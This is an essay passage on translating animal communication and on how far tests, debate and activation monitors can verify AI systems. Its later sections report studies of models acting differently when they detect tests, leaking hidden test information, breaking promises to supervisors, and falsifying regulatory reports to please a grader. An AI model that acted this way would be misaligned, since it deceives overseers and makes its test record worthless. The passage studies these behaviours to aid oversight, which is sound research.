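A more hopeful theory came from researchers at Project CETI, which studies sperm whales. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, asked when someone could learn to translate a language without paired texts. Their idea is that a wrong translator will eventually produce nonsense. The language model GPT-3 rated "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times as likely as "The calf nursed from its father", so a translator that confused mothers with fathers would produce many unlikely sentences.

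The theory assumes that a correct translator exists, such as a mermaid fluent in both whale and English, and that it is among the candidates. The main version also assumes that different messages always have different translations. The theory needs a prior, which gives each English text a probability based on how plausible it is as a translation. A language model could supply one, as long as it never gave a correct translation a probability of zero. The method picks the candidate translator whose translations are most plausible overall.

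Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle. The known English facts are that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks and herring eat mysidacea (small crustaceans). The Welsh sentences are "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". *Bwytaodd* is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". *Siarc* appears twice in one sentence, as only "sharks" does in English, so the two words match. That makes *eog* "salmon" and *bennog* "herring".

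For random networks of facts like these, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability, the chosen translator's error rate is at most a constant times

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m)

Here n is the number of things the English facts cover, r is the number the other language covers, and m is the number of sentences collected in it. The average number of facts about each thing is d, and α measures how well the two sets of facts agree, from 0 to 1. Collecting more sentences shrinks only the second term. The first term shrinks when the two sets of facts agree more or when there are more facts about each thing, so a rich language can be easier to translate than a simple one.

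A second model in the same paper drops the assumption about structure. It requires only that some texts, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", are absurd in both languages. If a fraction α of possible texts is nonsense, |T| is the number of texts the source language started with, and |Θ| is the number of candidate translators, then with 99% probability

error ≤ (6/α) × max(1/m, 16/|T|) × ln(600|Θ|)

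If half of all texts are nonsense and it takes 1,000 bits to specify a translator, about 84,000 texts would guarantee an error rate below 10%, provided the language had at least 1.3 million texts. A neural network with 5 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, would need more than six trillion texts for the same guarantee. But it might do well with far fewer, since the formula gives only a cautious upper limit.

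The theory only partly answers Christiano. It depends on restricting the translator so much that it can't keep a false story consistent, whereas a large language model is very good at inventing consistent stories. The proofs also don't show how to find the right translator in a reasonable amount of computer time, and the experiments used only artificial languages. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that two beings could even talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

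### Shuffling a whale's conversation

One way to restrict a translator is to show it only a little text at a time. Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, turned this into a test:

1. Divide a conversation into turns, according to which animal is calling.
2. Have the system translate each turn separately.
3. Show a judge the translated turns in their original order and in a shuffled order, without revealing which is which.
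4. Count how often the judge finds the original order more coherent.

A system that invents each turn without seeing the others should score about 0.5, the same as guessing. If a young whale asks to dive, its mother answers that they surfaced only ten breaths ago, and the young whale insists it was fifty, the turns make sense in only one order.

No whale translator has a known accuracy, so Paradise and colleagues tried the test on human languages with little digital text. Fifteen OpenAI models translated the opening paragraphs of 100 Wikipedia articles from ten languages, including Lao, Santali and Yakut. GPT-5 judged ten shuffles of each translation, and GPT-4 separately scored the translations against English versions of the articles. When the researchers averaged the scores for each model, the two measures correlated at 0.96. For single translations the correlation was only 0.54, partly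 because the English articles weren't direct translations.

The test therefore looks better for ranking systems than for checking one conversation. Paradise and colleagues also ran it on ten invented languages, where the correlation across models was 0.78. But they gave the translators a description of each language, which nobody can do for whale communication.

The test can also reject a perfect translator. If cows mostly call "I'm here. Where are you?", shuffling the calls changes nothing. The test can pass a bad translator too. If each turn began with a number, a system that translated only the numbers could get a perfect score, although anyone who read the output would notice. A consistent mistake would be harder to catch, because if the system always translated the whales' word for "heartbeats" as "breaths", the conversation would still make sense in its original order.

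Researchers could look for such mistakes by playing sounds to whales and checking whether they respond as the translation predicts. Atmos' *We Are One Step Closer to Understanding Whales. What Now?* reports that Project CETI hopes to run such experiments with calls from its WhAM model, though the project founder's more immediate goal is to learn to listen. Playback can disturb the animals. Paradise and colleagues cite a study in which sperm whales broke off feeding or resting dives when they heard killer whale calls.

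Even unlimited observation might not determine a single translation. In 1960 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" fits just as well, because whenever a rabbit is present, so are its parts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that Quine thought there was no fact about which translation is right, not just that the right one is hard to find. If he was right, the mermaid's translation would be only one of several acceptable ones. This matters less in practice than it may seem, because a hunter would aim at the same place under either translation. A lost "not" changes what people do, so their behaviour can reveal the error. Quine's argument is more troubling for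 talk that has little connection to anything visible, such as a whale's remarks about last year.

### Why a good record may mean less

A track record can mislead even when competent people have checked every answer in it. The record predicts future work only if the checked work resembles the work people rely on. If a system behaves differently when it detects a check, its checked work will differ from the work people rely on, however carefully the testers choose their examples.

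Suppose an AI agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 5% of ordinary tasks but never when it detects a test. If it detects every test, testers who run 3,000 will see no shortcuts, and they will conclude from the rule of three, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%. The true rate in ordinary use is 50 times that limit. Running 30,000 tests would lower the limit to 0.01%, but the true rate would still be 5%.

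Good scores also cannot distinguish a system that does what its developers intend from one that does whatever it expects to score well. If both kinds of system pass 99% of tests, a pass leaves the odds between them unchanged, because it multiplies those odds by 0.99/0.99, or 1. Goldman's novice likewise learns nothing from a second expert who would agree with the first whether or not the claim was true.

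Training can push models towards this behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often a program, scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader usually rewards what the developers want, so Højmark's team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, had to separate the two:

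1. They had a language model write thousands of fictional memos, articles and papers. In these, the grader preferred one thing and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leaders, preferred the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model under study on these documents, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

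If R is how often a copy shows some feature, such as single quotation marks in its code, the measure is

gap = R(grader wants it, users don't) − R(users want it, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model agrees with the grader. For the main comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds so that a change could still show in features that were already very common or very rare.

They applied this to four saved stages of OpenAI's o3 training, using three trivial choices of coding style. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later stages sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional EU law. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on some sets and mixed on others.

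The researchers then tested the model on a choice that mattered more. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with each result based on about 300 attempts.

| Stage of training | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
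|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both columns, the documents said OpenAI's leaders had the opposite preference. So the late version was most honest when the documents said OpenAI's leaders cared more about finishing the task. A second test, involving falsifying regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

These were versions of o3 from a run without safety training, not the model OpenAI released. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and training on the fictional documents may have changed the model in other ways. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method mostly identified which model was which, though it often failed to recognize the one trained to please users. The study is good evidence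 that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader, but it doesn't measure how common this is in products.

Keeping a test hidden may not be enough either. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model made intermediate submissions containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

Some models can also tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found that all 12 models they studied did so better than chance. The evidence is mixed on whether this changes their behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing a model's written reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and another, on openly available reasoning models, in which similar changes had small effects at most. *The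 Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes training at OpenAI that reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from recognizing tests. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

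### Checking with the help of other models

Debate may still help people judge claims they can't assess on their own, provided somebody can argue for the answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate in experiments with 507 people. The claims concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

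Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single model argued for one answer, which could be true or false, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. Combining several judges' answers by weighted vote did better still, at 65.3%. Debate helped, but individual judges were still wrong on more than 40% of two-choice questions, which is far too often for a clinic deciding whether a dose is safe.

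Replacing the people with weaker models would be cheaper, but the results were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of four oversight methods. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between the supervisor and the system, but every method worked less well as the system grew stronger.

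A judge can also reach the right verdict and still be misled. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater may choose true evidence and frame it so that the judge misinterprets it. For example, a debater could prove that a drug halves a risk without mentioning that the risk was one in a million.

None of this solves the Klingon problem. Carro and colleagues could measure accuracy only because they already knew which claims were true. Their debaters could also make their case in a few hundred words, but the evidence for the meaning of "qapla" might be spread thinly over a million sentences.

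### Tests made from real use

If a model can recognize artificial tests, testers can use real requests instead. Li and colleagues describe a method, proposed by Williams and colleagues in 2025, in which testers take a real conversation, delete the last reply and have the model under test write a new one. The request is genuine, although the conversation is over and nobody will act on the reply.

The rest of the conversation may still contain replies by a different model. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the final messages and found that the original model's identity still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations appeared to other models. They recommend using conversations with the same family of models where possible. Their experiment did not measure whether models behaved differently in these conversations.

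The clinic's audit avoids much of this difficulty. A computer chooses which sheets the pharmacist will check only after the system has translated them for real patients, so the system can't take extra care over those sheets. The system could still behave differently if it detected that the clinic had stopped auditing altogether, so the clinic shouldn't rely on an old audit for long.

Checking afterwards is less useful for an AI agent that can delete records or send money, because a single bad action may do most of the damage. Testers have to test the agent in a simulation first, but it may detect that the situation isn't real.

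### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study a model's activations, the numbers its network computes while it processes text. Højmark and colleagues cite work at Anthropic on training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 in which neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. A monitor that read the activations found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of the sampled episodes. For Claude Fable 5, researchers suppressed the internal pattern associated with the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training scores fell, which suggests the pattern had been affecting what it did.

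Researchers can use the same approach to make tests more realistic. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This is encouraging, but they had created the difference themselves and knew what to look for. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a case closer to practice. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to write that it was being tested, the model sometimes behaved worse in scenarios designed to tempt it.

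These methods are a first step towards what Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic trust, which comes from understanding how a model works, but they are still far from fully explaining why a model gave a particular answer. A monitor can miss patterns its designers didn't know about, and adjusting activations may change more than the testers intend. Customers usually can't use these methods, because the methods require access to the model's internals. A clinic that uses a model through a website would have to rely on the vendor, or on an outside evaluator who got access from the vendor.
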